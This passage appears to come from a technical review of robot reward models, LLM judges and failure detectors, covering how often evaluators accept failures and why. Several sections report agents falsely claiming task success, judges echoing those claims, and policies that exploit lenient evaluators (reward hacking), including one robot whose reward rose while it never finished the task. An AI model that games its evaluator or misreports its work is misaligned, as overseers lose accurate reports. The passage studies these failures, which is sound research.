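Within each stage, the label is still based on elapsed time. The annotators also marked mistakes, but Chen and colleagues excluded those recordings from training, so the labels never fall. To teach the model about declining progress, they relied on rewound video, which plays part of a successful recording backwards.

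The complete system put 35 of 36 real robot rollouts in the right category, against 27 for ReWiND. The rollouts were split evenly among successes, partial successes and failures. One failure ended with the robot putting an unfolded shirt in the corner where the folded one belonged. ReWiND gave that ending a high score, while the stage-based model's score reflected the failure.

Chen and colleagues then used predicted changes in progress to weight each action in imitation learning. The resulting policy folded a flattened shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. Ordinary imitation of the same recordings produced 1 and 0 successes, and weighting by ReWiND's scores produced 6 and 3. The quality of the evaluator therefore seems to matter a lot, although 12 trials is a small sample.

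### Averaging over similar states

Zhao and colleagues correct the labels without human annotation. They use the same averaging that gave frames 1 and 6 a shared score, but apply it across recordings and before training. A pretrained image model first turns every frame into a vector. For a frame with label g, the method finds the most similar frame in each of the other recordings, considering only frames whose labels lie within 0.3 of g. It discards any match with a cosine similarity below 0.90. The new label is the average of the remaining matches' labels. If no matches remain, the label stays at g.

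Each recording contributes at most one frame, because neighbouring frames share the same timing error and averaging them would not reduce it.

The method suits cloth folding, where a slip usually undoes part of the work and similar states recur often. In 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding garments, 98% of frames had a similar enough frame in another recording. After correction, 13.4% of frames received a negative advantage, meaning the label fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds. The corrected labels still had a 0.98 correlation with elapsed time. Nobody had measured true progress in these recordings, so it is unknown how many of the falls in the label were real regressions.

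The limit of 0.3 matters more for the cup. Frame 6 has the label 0.6, so the method searches only frames labelled between 0.3 and 0.9. The matching table scene in clean recordings is labelled near 0.1, which is out of range. The correction can't bring frame 6 below 0.3, and it may not change the label at all. A wider search would find the right scene, but it would also confuse early and late stages that look alike.

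To test the labels on a robot, Zhao and colleagues marked the 20% of frames with the highest corrected advantage as good examples and trained a policy with those marks. It succeeded in 142 of 180 trials, against 131 for a policy trained on the same recordings without advantage marks. This is weak evidence for the correction, because a difference of 11 successes could easily be chance and 8 of the 11 came from one of the six tablecloth conditions. The experiment also doesn't show whether corrected labels work better than raw time labels, since the comparison policy used neither.

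### Building the drop into the target

Cao and colleagues calculate progress labels from human annotations. Annotators mark where each subtask starts and ends and whether it succeeded. They also mark intervals of "suboptimal" execution, such as holding a screw out of line with its hole, and "regressed" execution, such as dropping it. Progress within the subtask rises during each attempt, 20 times faster in normal execution than in suboptimal execution. It drops to zero when regressed execution begins and stays there until the robot starts to recover.

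In the worked example, a robot assembling a model airplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw, which it drops after 8.33 seconds. The target for an interrupted attempt is 0.95 × min(1, duration/9 seconds), so it reaches 0.95 × 8.33/9 ≈ 0.88 just before the drop. Both constants are specific to this subtask and come from more than 20 trials, some with deliberately induced failures. The target then stays at 0 for 19 seconds while the robot fetches a drill, holds it over the empty hole and puts it back. It climbs to 1 as the robot recovers the screw and inserts it. Just before the recovery begins, a progress label taken from elapsed time in the same subtask would be 0.73 instead of 0.

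For the whole task, the target is the number of completed subtasks plus progress on the current one, divided by nine. It falls from 0.76 to 6/9 ≈ 0.67 and then rises to 7/9 ≈ 0.78. The robot keeps credit for the wing it has already attached. This assumes a local failure leaves earlier work intact, which would be false if the robot knocked the wing off while reaching for the screw.

In the clearest test, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same evaluator, *ROBOMETER*, on its original targets and on their own, changing only the labels. With the new targets, Down–Up rose from 59.7% to 70.2% on airplane assembly and from 49.3% to 84.9% on car assembly. Scores were sampled about once a second, so random scores would pass about 60% of the time, and the original targets did no better on either task. Accuracy at ranking good execution above bad also rose, from 63.9% to 83.8% and from 76.0% to 87.0%,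 so the new scores were probably not just noisier.

Their own model had a root-mean-square error of 0.180 on 50 unfamiliar tasks, against 0.227 for the best alternative. The reference curves followed the same construction rules as the model's training labels, so the lower error mostly shows how well the model learned those rules. The policy results don't depend on the rules, but they come from few trials. Rewards from the model gave success rates of 65.0% over 20 trials of one task and 66.7% over 12 trials of another, compared with 50.0% and 41.7% for the best competing rewards.

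The annotation takes about 1.5 minutes per minute of video, against 2.6 minutes when people assign progress numbers directly.

### Relations between states

Nie and colleagues avoid numerical targets for setbacks because it is hard to say how much progress remains after a cup falls, though it is clearly less than just before the fall. They keep the label t/T for successful recordings without setbacks, and for the rest they train on comparisons between moments in the same recording.

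When a robot loses progress and restores it, an annotator marks the state before the loss, the states during it and the restored state. If p_a and p_r are the model's current scores for the states before the loss and after recovery, a frame during the loss with score p incurs the penalty

max(0, p − min(p_a, p_r) + m)²

where the margin m is normally 0.1. Suppose that a clock-like model scores frames 4, 6 and 9 of the cup recording at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The penalty for frame 6 is (0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1)² = 0.09, and it disappears once the score is at or below 0.3. The relation fixes the direction of the change but not its size, so a score of 0.3 satisfies it even though the robot is back at the start.

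Similar penalties cover stalls, losses that the robot never repairs, and attempts that stop advancing before the recording ends. Training required both the relations and the time labels. A model that continued training on relations alone satisfied more of them in held-out recordings than the other models did, but its scores varied by only 0.002 on average within a recording, far too little for a useful reward. The time labels keep the scores spread between 0 and 1.

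Policies trained with these rewards beat the best alternative by 10 to 14 percentage points on each of four groups of simulated robot tasks in LIBERO. On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, they averaged 60.0% on three insertion tasks and 90.0% on three simpler manipulation tasks. With *ROBOMETER* as the evaluator, the averages were 37.8% and 81.7%. For each real task, both evaluators had adapted to five successful and five suboptimal recordings, and marking the events in the suboptimal ones took a person about one minute.

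### Slips and failed attempts

Corrected labels can teach an evaluator about slips in successful recordings, and some of this should carry over to failures. The scene just after a drop looks the same whether or not the robot later picks the cup up, so an evaluator that has learned to score it low should do so in both cases. But later in the failed attempt, the robot carries on without the cup and reaches states that no success contains. Neither averaging over successful recordings nor dividing them into stages supplies a label for those states.

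Chen and colleagues' results show how easy this gap is to miss. When they removed the rewound video from training, the error on held-out successful demonstrations barely changed (0.008, against 0.009 with it). But on robot rollouts, the model became too optimistic and put only 9 of 12 failures in the right category, down from 12 of 12. It still categorized most failures correctly with labels that only rise, although its training also included some deliberately wrong instructions.

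The methods of Cao and Nie can cover failed attempts, but only by using recordings of them. Cao and colleagues' rule assigns a label of zero to the whole of a final, unsuccessful attempt at a subtask. Nie and colleagues kept 72,592 real-robot recordings, of which 46,958 are failures.

How people label those failures also matters. In a controlled comparison on four LIBERO tasks, Nie and colleagues added the same 2,559 recordings, 1,720 of them failures, to the training data and labeled them in two ways. When the model learned only to prefer successful recordings to failed ones, the policy's success rate averaged over training was 19.4%, no better than the 19.6% with time labels alone. When it learned the relations between states, the average was 36.7%. Even so, on 46 held-out recordings in which the robot lost progress and never regained it, the model trained with both time labels and relations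 satisfied only 54% of the relations, up from 42% with time labels alone.

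## How often evaluators accept failures, and what it costs

An evaluator's errors matter when they change a decision, such as which of two attempts to keep. Tian and colleagues tested whether three robot evaluators pick the same attempts as people. The evaluators agreed with people fairly often on simple tasks but did little better than guessing on the hardest ones.

### Robot evaluators against human rankings

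The attempts came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites test robot policies on tasks they choose. Each tester writes an instruction, runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions without knowing which policy is which, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100.

Tian and colleagues scored the same attempts with ReWiND, with GVL (Ma and colleagues' shuffled-frame method, here using GPT-5) and with Robo-Dopamine, a vision-language model that its developers fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels. For each attempt, they added up the evaluator's scores over all frames. Then, among all pairs of attempts that people had scored differently, they calculated the fraction that the evaluator ranked in the same order as people did, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

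Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 when the robot only had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. It fell to the low or mid 0.60s for pouring and turning objects to a new position. For tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, it was 0.52 to 0.62.

Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores, because a longer attempt has more frames. In the cup example, true progress adds up to 3.0 for the clean success and 4.2 for the drop and regrasp, so even a perfect progress model would give the clumsier attempt a higher total. Agreement on rankings also doesn't measure how many failures an evaluator would accept at a given threshold.

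Two videos show the problem more directly. In one from RoboArena, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate, but ReWiND's and GVL's scores keep rising. In the other, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction is to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, and all three evaluators still give high scores. The lid example is more convincing because the instruction explicitly forbids the collision. In the nuts example, a progress score arguably should rise while some nuts are reaching the plate.

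Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of failure data, but their comparison can't isolate that cause because ReWiND already trains on artificial failures and GVL involves no robot training.

### Adding failures to the prompt

A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Tian and colleagues put examples of failure into GVL's prompt, which let them vary the examples while keeping the model fixed. The simplest examples were short descriptions of how robots tend to fail at the task, which a language model condensed from comments by RoboArena's human testers. The next version added video frames of real failures, and the last also gave a score for each moment of a failed attempt. Nobody had scored these moments by hand, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had, and used its scores for the worse attempt.

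The written descriptions made little difference. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures are easy to see, but didn't help with the hardest tasks. Adding the scores improved accuracy by about 10% on pouring and tool use. In one video, the robot dropped a wiper partway through the task. GVL's scores fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included a scored failure.

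This is decent evidence that an evaluator can use real failures and that describing them in words is a poor substitute. It is weaker evidence that the evaluator needed failures in particular. The experiment didn't test successful examples from the same tasks, which might have helped too, and the last version added information about human preferences along with the failures.

One objection Tian and colleagues address is that vision-language models are already trained on web data containing plenty of accidents and failures. They agree, but argue that general web data is a poor substitute for examples that show robots and reflect how people judge robots' mistakes. This fits the result with written descriptions, where telling GPT-5 to look for spills barely helped it detect them, even though it has presumably learned what spilling is.

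Another objection is that evaluators miss failures mainly because cameras don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these attempts accurately without such signals. That seems right for nuts on a table, although a person standing beside the robot may see more than its cameras do.

With only successes as data, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often the evaluator accepts failures, which agrees with the theory. Estimating the evaluator's uncertainty, which some might prefer to collecting dangerous or expensive failures, doesn't remove this difficulty. A cautious evaluator may still limit false acceptances, but it would raise more false alarms.

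Finally, programmers could write explicit rules for success. Tian and colleagues think rules could complement learned evaluators but are hard to write for open-ended tasks. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) supports the second point. Experts labeled 1,302 rollouts by web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. The benchmarks' own rules accepted only 56% of the rollouts the experts considered successful. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

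### Language-model judges

Language-model judges also accept many failures, but they weren't trained only on successes. Their training text is full of wrong answers, bug reports and criticism, so they may accept failures for a different reason than robot evaluators do.

Overall accuracy can hide how often a judge accepts failures, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so that rate needs its own measurement. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Experts had checked the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge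 with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (92.5%).

For agents that operate computers, three groups measured how judges treat successes and, separately, how they treat failures. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested many models on about 1,300 web and desktop rollouts. They also tried a two-step prompt, in which the model sees only the task and the opening screen, describes what doing the task well would involve, and then judges the rollout against that description.

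*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares existing judges with the Universal Verifier, which writes success criteria before looking at the rollout, then searches all the screenshots for evidence about each criterion. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge investigate after the agent has finished, for example by opening a file to check that an edit was saved. The VeriCUA system can decline to decide, which counts as a rejection here.

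| Judge | Rollouts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Web and desktop, Andrade and colleagues | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | The same | 86% | 22% |
| GPT-5 with two-step prompt | The same | 85% | 13% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | Web, Rosset and colleagues | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | The same | 82% | 28% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | The same | 69% | 8% |
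| Plain judge with Gemini 3 Flash | Desktop, *VeriCUA* | 75% | 28% |
| VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash | The same | 71% | 14% |

The tasks differ between groups, so only rows from the same group are comparable. Within each group, a stronger model or a more careful procedure accepts far fewer failures but usually rejects more successes. For example, on a second set of 140 rollouts, switching the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failures it accepted from 45% to 10% but raised the share of successes it rejected from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures on that set, but Rosset and colleagues had used the set to develop the system, so the 8% in the table is a better guide.

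The labels are imperfect too. Andrade and colleagues and the VeriCUA group took theirs from scripts that check the software's final state. Such scripts sometimes reject real successes, so some of the apparent false acceptances may be correct. People can also label failures as successes. When Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. Either they had missed those failures the first time or they were deferring to the verifier.

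*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader comparison of 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled rollouts. On 284 hard cases, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, the best judge was less than 70% accurate and the average was 52%. The judges were much more likely to accept a failed rollout in which the agent claimed success than to reject a successful one.

### What misleads the judges

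Evaluators seem to accept failures largely because they rely on the agent's own account of its work. In one example from Lù and colleagues, an agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

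Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this effect in simulated customer service, where a database shows whether the agent issued the refund or changed the booking. Confident closing language raised judges' estimates that the task was complete by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded. Advani then tested whether judges could separate real successes from failures that the agent had reported as successes. Judges were scored on how often they ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of five models and five prompts scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the full specification of the task.

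Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much if it tends to make the same mistake. On the web tasks, Andrade and colleagues found that a judge gave the right verdict on failed rollouts in only 48% of samples, so a majority vote raised the share of failures it rejected from 47% to 48%. Jain and colleagues had a little more success by rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected. This caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

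The two-step prompt changes neither the model nor its training data, yet it cut GPT-5's false acceptance rate from 22% to 13%. The model must already have been able to reject some of the failures it had accepted, so a lack of failure data can't fully explain why judges accept failures.

Labelled failures can still help. Advani trained a simple classifier on word counts from real successes and false claims of success, and it scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. Advani identified the false claims by the wording of the agent's last message, which may have made them easier to detect. However, removing that message from the classifier's input made little difference. Examples of failure can therefore improve an evaluator whose problem had another cause, and the same caution applies to the robot experiment with GVL.

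### How many accepted rollouts are failures

Suppose a policy succeeds in 20% of its rollouts, and the evaluator accepts 95% of successes and 30% of failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it accepts 190 of the 200 successes and 240 of the 800 failures. Failures make up 240 of the 430 accepted rollouts, or 56%. If the evaluator accepted only 5% of failures, it would accept 40 of them, and they would make up 17% of the 230 accepted rollouts.

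In general, if the policy succeeds with probability s and the evaluator accepts a fraction a of successes and a fraction f of failures, the share of failures among accepted rollouts is

(1 − s)f / [sa + (1 − s)f]

The result depends heavily on how good the policy already is. With a = 95%, the shares are:

| True success rate | 30% of failures accepted | 5% of failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 50% |
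| 20% | 56% | 17% |
| 50% | 24% | 5% |
| 80% | 7% | 1% |

An evaluator that works well for a strong policy can therefore be useless for a weak one, which is usually the policy that most needs training. At 20% true success, reducing false acceptance cleans the data more than reducing false rejection. Accepting every success instead of 95% of them only lowers the share of failures in the accepted data from 56% to 55%, while halving false acceptance to 15% lowers it to 39%. Even an evaluator that rejects half of all successes produces cleaner data if it accepts only 5% of failures. From 1,000 attempts, it keeps 100 successes and 40 failures, so failures make up 29% of the dataset, though the dataset is a third the size of the original evaluator's.

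The measured rates for judges give similar results. If 20% of rollouts succeed, failures would make up 73% of the rollouts accepted by the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o, 58% of those it accepts with GPT-5.2, and 32% of those the Universal Verifier accepts. Precision, the share of accepted rollouts that really succeed, is hard to compare between tests because it depends on how many rollouts succeed in each test. Lù and colleagues found that none of their 12 judges exceeded 70% precision. So at least 30% of the rollouts each judge accepted were failures, which is different from accepting 30% of failures.

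*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports results for a final check on 229 simulated retail-service rollouts, which rejected 83 of 137 failures and 16 of 92 successes. The check reduced the share of failures from 60% of all rollouts to 42% of those it accepted (54 of 130). Anyone training on the accepted rollouts would still be copying a lot of failures.

False acceptance also makes a policy look better than it is. The policy in the first example succeeds 20% of the time but has an acceptance rate of 43%. Someone who has measured a and f on a sample with human labels can recover the true rate as (0.43 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30) = 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends adjusting for this bias, and notes that it can raise or lower the estimate. With a = 90% and f = 30%, a judge overestimates success rates below 75% and underestimates those above.

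This correction only works if the error rates are the same for the policies being compared, and they may not be. In a study by Lù and colleagues, experts found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time on WebArena, a set of web tasks, and one built on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 33.3% of the time. A GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, reversing their order. Correcting the average also doesn't identify which accepted rollouts are failures, so it can't be used to clean a training set.

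### Why optimisation finds the errors

Errors would be fairly harmless if they were spread evenly across failures. If every failure had the same 30% chance of being accepted, behaviour that succeeds with probability q would earn an average reward of 0.30 + 0.65q. The average reward would always rise with the success rate, and the errors would mainly add noise.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects for a judge's errors by estimating how often it accepts failures and how often it misses successes on each operating system, then adjusting the reward to match. The paper treats accepted failures as more harmful because they reinforce wrong behaviour, while missed successes mostly slow learning.

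But real errors tend to cluster. An evaluator that can't detect whether the gripper is holding the cup will accept nearly every rollout in which an empty gripper opens over the box, even if it rejects almost all other failures. A correction based on average error rates can't remove the reward for those rollouts. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy can learn this behavior without any information about the evaluator.

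Picking the highest-scoring of many attempts has a similar effect. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed and score 0.90, 79% fail and score lower, and 1% fail but score 0.95, perhaps because the arm hides the empty gripper from the camera. The evaluator scores only one failure in 80 above the successes. With K attempts, it picks a success if at least one attempt succeeds and none scores 0.95, which has probability 0.99ᴷ − 0.79ᴷ.

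| Attempts to choose from | Chance of picking a success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | less than 1% |

The first few attempts help a lot. After that, more attempts mostly raise the chance that the evaluator mistakes a failure for a success. Testing the evaluator on randomly chosen rollouts would miss this problem almost entirely, because such failures are so rare among them.

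Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards failures that the evaluator accepts, so a failure that began as one attempt in a hundred can become the policy's normal behaviour. Any false acceptance rate that was accurate before training is then out of date.

Better evaluators would help a lot even without better policies. Terminal-Bench is a set of command-line tasks for agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that for 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt by the systems on the public leaderboard succeeded. A perfect evaluator choosing among those attempts would therefore reach that score. Standard judges fall short partly because they give tied scores 27% of the time, which leaves the choice to chance.

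A lenient evaluator can be worse than none. Andrade and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it, with a judge deciding when the robot should replan. The robot finished both parts in 24% of attempts without a judge, 16% with an ordinary judge, and 32% with a judge given the two-step prompt. With the ordinary judge, it did complete at least one part more often than it did alone. They attribute the drop in full completions to the ordinary judge triggering too few new plans. This is only one task, but the result fits their web experiments, in which agents retried tasks after receiving a verdict. Over three rounds, correct verdicts raised the success rate by up to 21 percentage points, while an ordinary judge's verdicts barely improved it.

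### Putting false acceptance first

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task, with a small vision-language model as the only source of reward. The policy exploited this evaluator, and its reward rose steadily during training even though the robot never completed the task.

An evaluator with a low false acceptance rate can still reward failure more than success if it accepts successes even less often. On clips from three demonstrations, the evaluator accepted 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished but only 0.6% of those in which it was complete, so failing earned more reward on average than succeeding.

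The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites the instruction. A person first marks the frames in a few demonstrations where the task is complete. The method then cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at different frames. Clips that end before the task is complete serve as labelled failures, even though every demonstration succeeded. The successful clean cup demonstration, for example, would supply four failures and one success.

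A second model then looks at a demonstration and some clips that the evaluator misjudged, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the new wording if it increases

(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 × (share of successes accepted)

Because accepting successes has so little weight, the score depends almost entirely on how often the evaluator accepts failures. Rejecting one more percentage point of failures counts as much as accepting every success instead of none. But an evaluator that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that reaches that point rarely recovers. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times, using two different models to propose instructions, and keep the best result.

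On a can-moving task, the evaluator accepted every success and 26.1% of failures with the original instruction. With the new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of successes and no failures. The tradeoff was worse on some other tasks. On a second nut-assembly task, the new instruction reduced the share of failures accepted from 1.4% to zero, but it also reduced the share of successes accepted from 33.3% to 6.7%.

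These zeros are probably optimistic, because the method chose each instruction using the same clips. The clips also show only unfinished work by a competent demonstrator. None shows a can that the robot has dropped beside its target, so the evaluator might still accept that failure.

Still, there is good reason to tolerate so many missed successes if the evaluator accepts no failures. With 69% of successes accepted, the average reward is 0.69q, and the policy can increase it only by succeeding more often or in ways that the evaluator accepts. Rewards are less frequent, so learning may be slower.

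The new instructions also produced better policies, with success rates on four simulated tasks up to 40% higher than with the other model-based rewards tested. Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about as high as with a hand-written check of the gripper's position. This result comes from three training runs on a single task.

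## Detecting failure as a departure from successful behaviour

The best case against the claim that evaluators need failure data comes from detectors that flag departures from successful behaviour. A robot can drop a cup, tip it over, miss the box or jam the cup against its edge, and a classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. A model of successful behaviour doesn't need examples of each failure. Xu and colleagues make this argument for FAIL-Detect, their detector for robots that learn by imitation.

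### Scoring the departure

FAIL-Detect first trains a model that scores each moment of a rollout, with higher scores for moments less like the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues compared nine ways of computing this score, and two did best overall.

The first, logpZO, models how observations are distributed in successful demonstrations. An observation O is a list of numbers that summarises the camera images and the robot's position. During training, the method mixes O with random noise Z in varying proportions, and a network f learns to predict Z − O from the mixture. The score for a new observation O is the squared length of Ẑ = O + f(O, 0). The score tends to be small for observations like those in training and larger for others.

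The second, random network distillation, uses two networks. One has fixed, random weights. The other is trained on successful demonstrations to predict the first network's output from the observation and the robot's planned actions. The score is the squared difference between the two outputs, and it tends to be larger on inputs unlike the training data.

### Setting the threshold

FAIL-Detect then uses conformal prediction, a method for setting a threshold from examples, to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. Suppose the policy completes the cup task nine times, in rollouts that the score model didn't train on, and the highest scores in those rollouts are

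2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 3.7, 4.4

With the threshold at 4.4, a tenth success causes a false alarm only if its peak is the highest of all ten. If the ten rollouts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest peak, so the chance is 1 in 10. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 raises the chance to 2 in 10. In general, with N successes, setting the threshold at the peak ranked ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom keeps the chance at or below α. For α = 0.05, this requires at least 19 successes. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) used exactly 19 per task in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, so their threshold was the highest peak.

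Some parts of a task, such as grasping, may always score higher than others, and a single threshold does not account for this. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that varies over time. It splits the calibration successes into two groups and uses the first to compute the average score μ_t at each moment t. For each rollout in the second group, it finds the largest departure from that average, scaled by s_t, which can reflect how much scores normally vary at that moment. A high quantile of these departures gives a width h, and the threshold is μ_t + h·s_t. The detector flags a rollout the first time its score exceeds this threshold.

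### What the guarantee covers

If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution as the calibration successes, the probability that it ever triggers an alarm is at most α. The share of failures that the detector misses has no corresponding limit.

Calibrating a detector on successes limits how many successes it wrongly flags, but doesn't ensure that it catches failures. A detector that ignored the video and gave each rollout a random number would, after calibration with α = 0.05, flag about 5% of successes and only about 5% of failures. Huang and colleagues calibrated several scores on the same successes with the same α, and the resulting detectors caught between 1.6% and 95.6% of failures, depending on the score and the camera.

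The conformal limit on false alarms also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the set someone actually collects may give a worse threshold, as Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. If the threshold is the highest peak among 19 successes, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

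With too few successes, a detector also can't guarantee its target false alarm rate. In one hardware test, Xu and colleagues set α to 5% but had only 12 successes for setting the width. Even using the largest of the 12 departures guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a similar detector, omits the small-sample correction and treats its error level as approximate.

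### How well FAIL-Detect works

Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes passed. Guessing would give 50%. The best failure score averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each setting, and identifying that score in advance would require testing on failures.

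The alarms often matched visible events. For example, the score jumped when a square nut slipped from the gripper and when two arms dropped a hammer while passing it between them.

Changes to the setting caused more trouble, though in simulation, thresholds from ordinary rollouts still worked after the camera moved up by 10 cm partway through the task. On the real robot, the researchers started with a crumpled towel and a stray spatula, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. The policies still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these rollouts, but some detectors flagged nearly every rollout when they used thresholds from the ordinary setting.

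Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable if smooth movement is part of the task. Otherwise, it redefines failure to match the detector's output.

Their other remedy is to recalibrate with successes from the new setting. But someone then has to run the policy there and label the results, and at a success rate of 52%, collecting 20 successes also produces about 18 failures. Not using failure data therefore saves less effort than it seems to.

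### Combining signals

FIPER, a later detector introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), tries to reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs at once. The first comes from applying random network distillation to the policy's internal representation of what it observes. The second is the entropy of many actions sampled from the policy, which measures how diffuse they are. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side may produce two tight clusters of actions, which have low entropy even if they are far apart. A diffuse spread suggests that the policy has no clear plan. FIPER adds up each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums are too high.

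Across five simulated and real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO. It caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. This version used a simple threshold, which the conformal guarantee doesn't cover. With a conformal band like FAIL-Detect's, it caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. That 16% is still well above the 1% to 10% error levels the researchers set, probably because the tests included changed settings. The researchers also chose the window length and type of threshold by comparing performance across these tasks, so failures influenced the design even though the detector never trained on them.

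Huang and colleagues instead check whether the scene changes as expected. Their model learns from successful demonstrations to predict a surgical robot's camera image four steps ahead from recent images and the robot's commands. The failure score is high when the actual image is unlikely under that prediction. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector caught 95.6% of 320 failures and wrongly flagged 2 of 80 successes. logpZO caught 61.9% of the failures with the same number of false alarms.

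The results depended heavily on the type of failure and the position of the camera:

| Failures | Caught with wrist camera | Caught with fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Poor or lost grip | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Wrong position or alignment | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Disturbed scene | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Faulty sensing or movement | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| All failures that the researchers induced | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| All failures that arose naturally | 87.8% | 20.0% |

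The last two rows regroup the same rollouts. The natural failures matter most for ordinary use, and the wrist-camera detector missed 11 of the 90. In seven of those 11, the robot failed to line up a ring with a post, a small position error that may look much like a success.

### Four cases

Detectors based on novelty work best on failures that produce scenes no demonstration contains, such as a cup slipping from the gripper and rolling away. Huang and colleagues' detector, for instance, caught all 40 failures in which simulated blood obscured the camera.

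Suppose the robot is told to put the cup in the box but puts a bowl in instead. If the demonstrations include the bowl task under its own instruction, every frame is familiar. A detector that uses only the images and the robot's position can't distinguish this failure from a success at the bowl task. Adding the instruction could help, since the demonstrations never pair the bowl video with the cup instruction. *RAFAIL* (2026) looks for unusual relationships between objects instead of unusual images, which is another partial solution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movements and a vision-language model for failures in which the robot acts consistently but doesn't solve the task.

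There is little evidence on how well detectors handle misunderstood instructions. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of instructions in simulation, and the policy's success rate fell to 6%. They left these rollouts out of their detection tests because so few succeeded. Their results show that failures can be hard to detect even when nothing has changed from training. On one such pushing task, four existing detectors, including logpZO and random network distillation, had balanced accuracies of only 50% to 55%.

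These detectors also mistake unusual successes for failures. The robot might reach the cup from the left when every demonstrator reached from the right, or someone might have changed the tablecloth. Across the same tests, which mostly involved changed settings, logpZO passed only 58% of successes and random network distillation 54%. *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that such detectors also tend to raise alarms too early. *EqC* (2026) therefore labels rollouts only by whether the robot completed the task, so that detectors score lower when they interrupt unfamiliar but competent behaviour.

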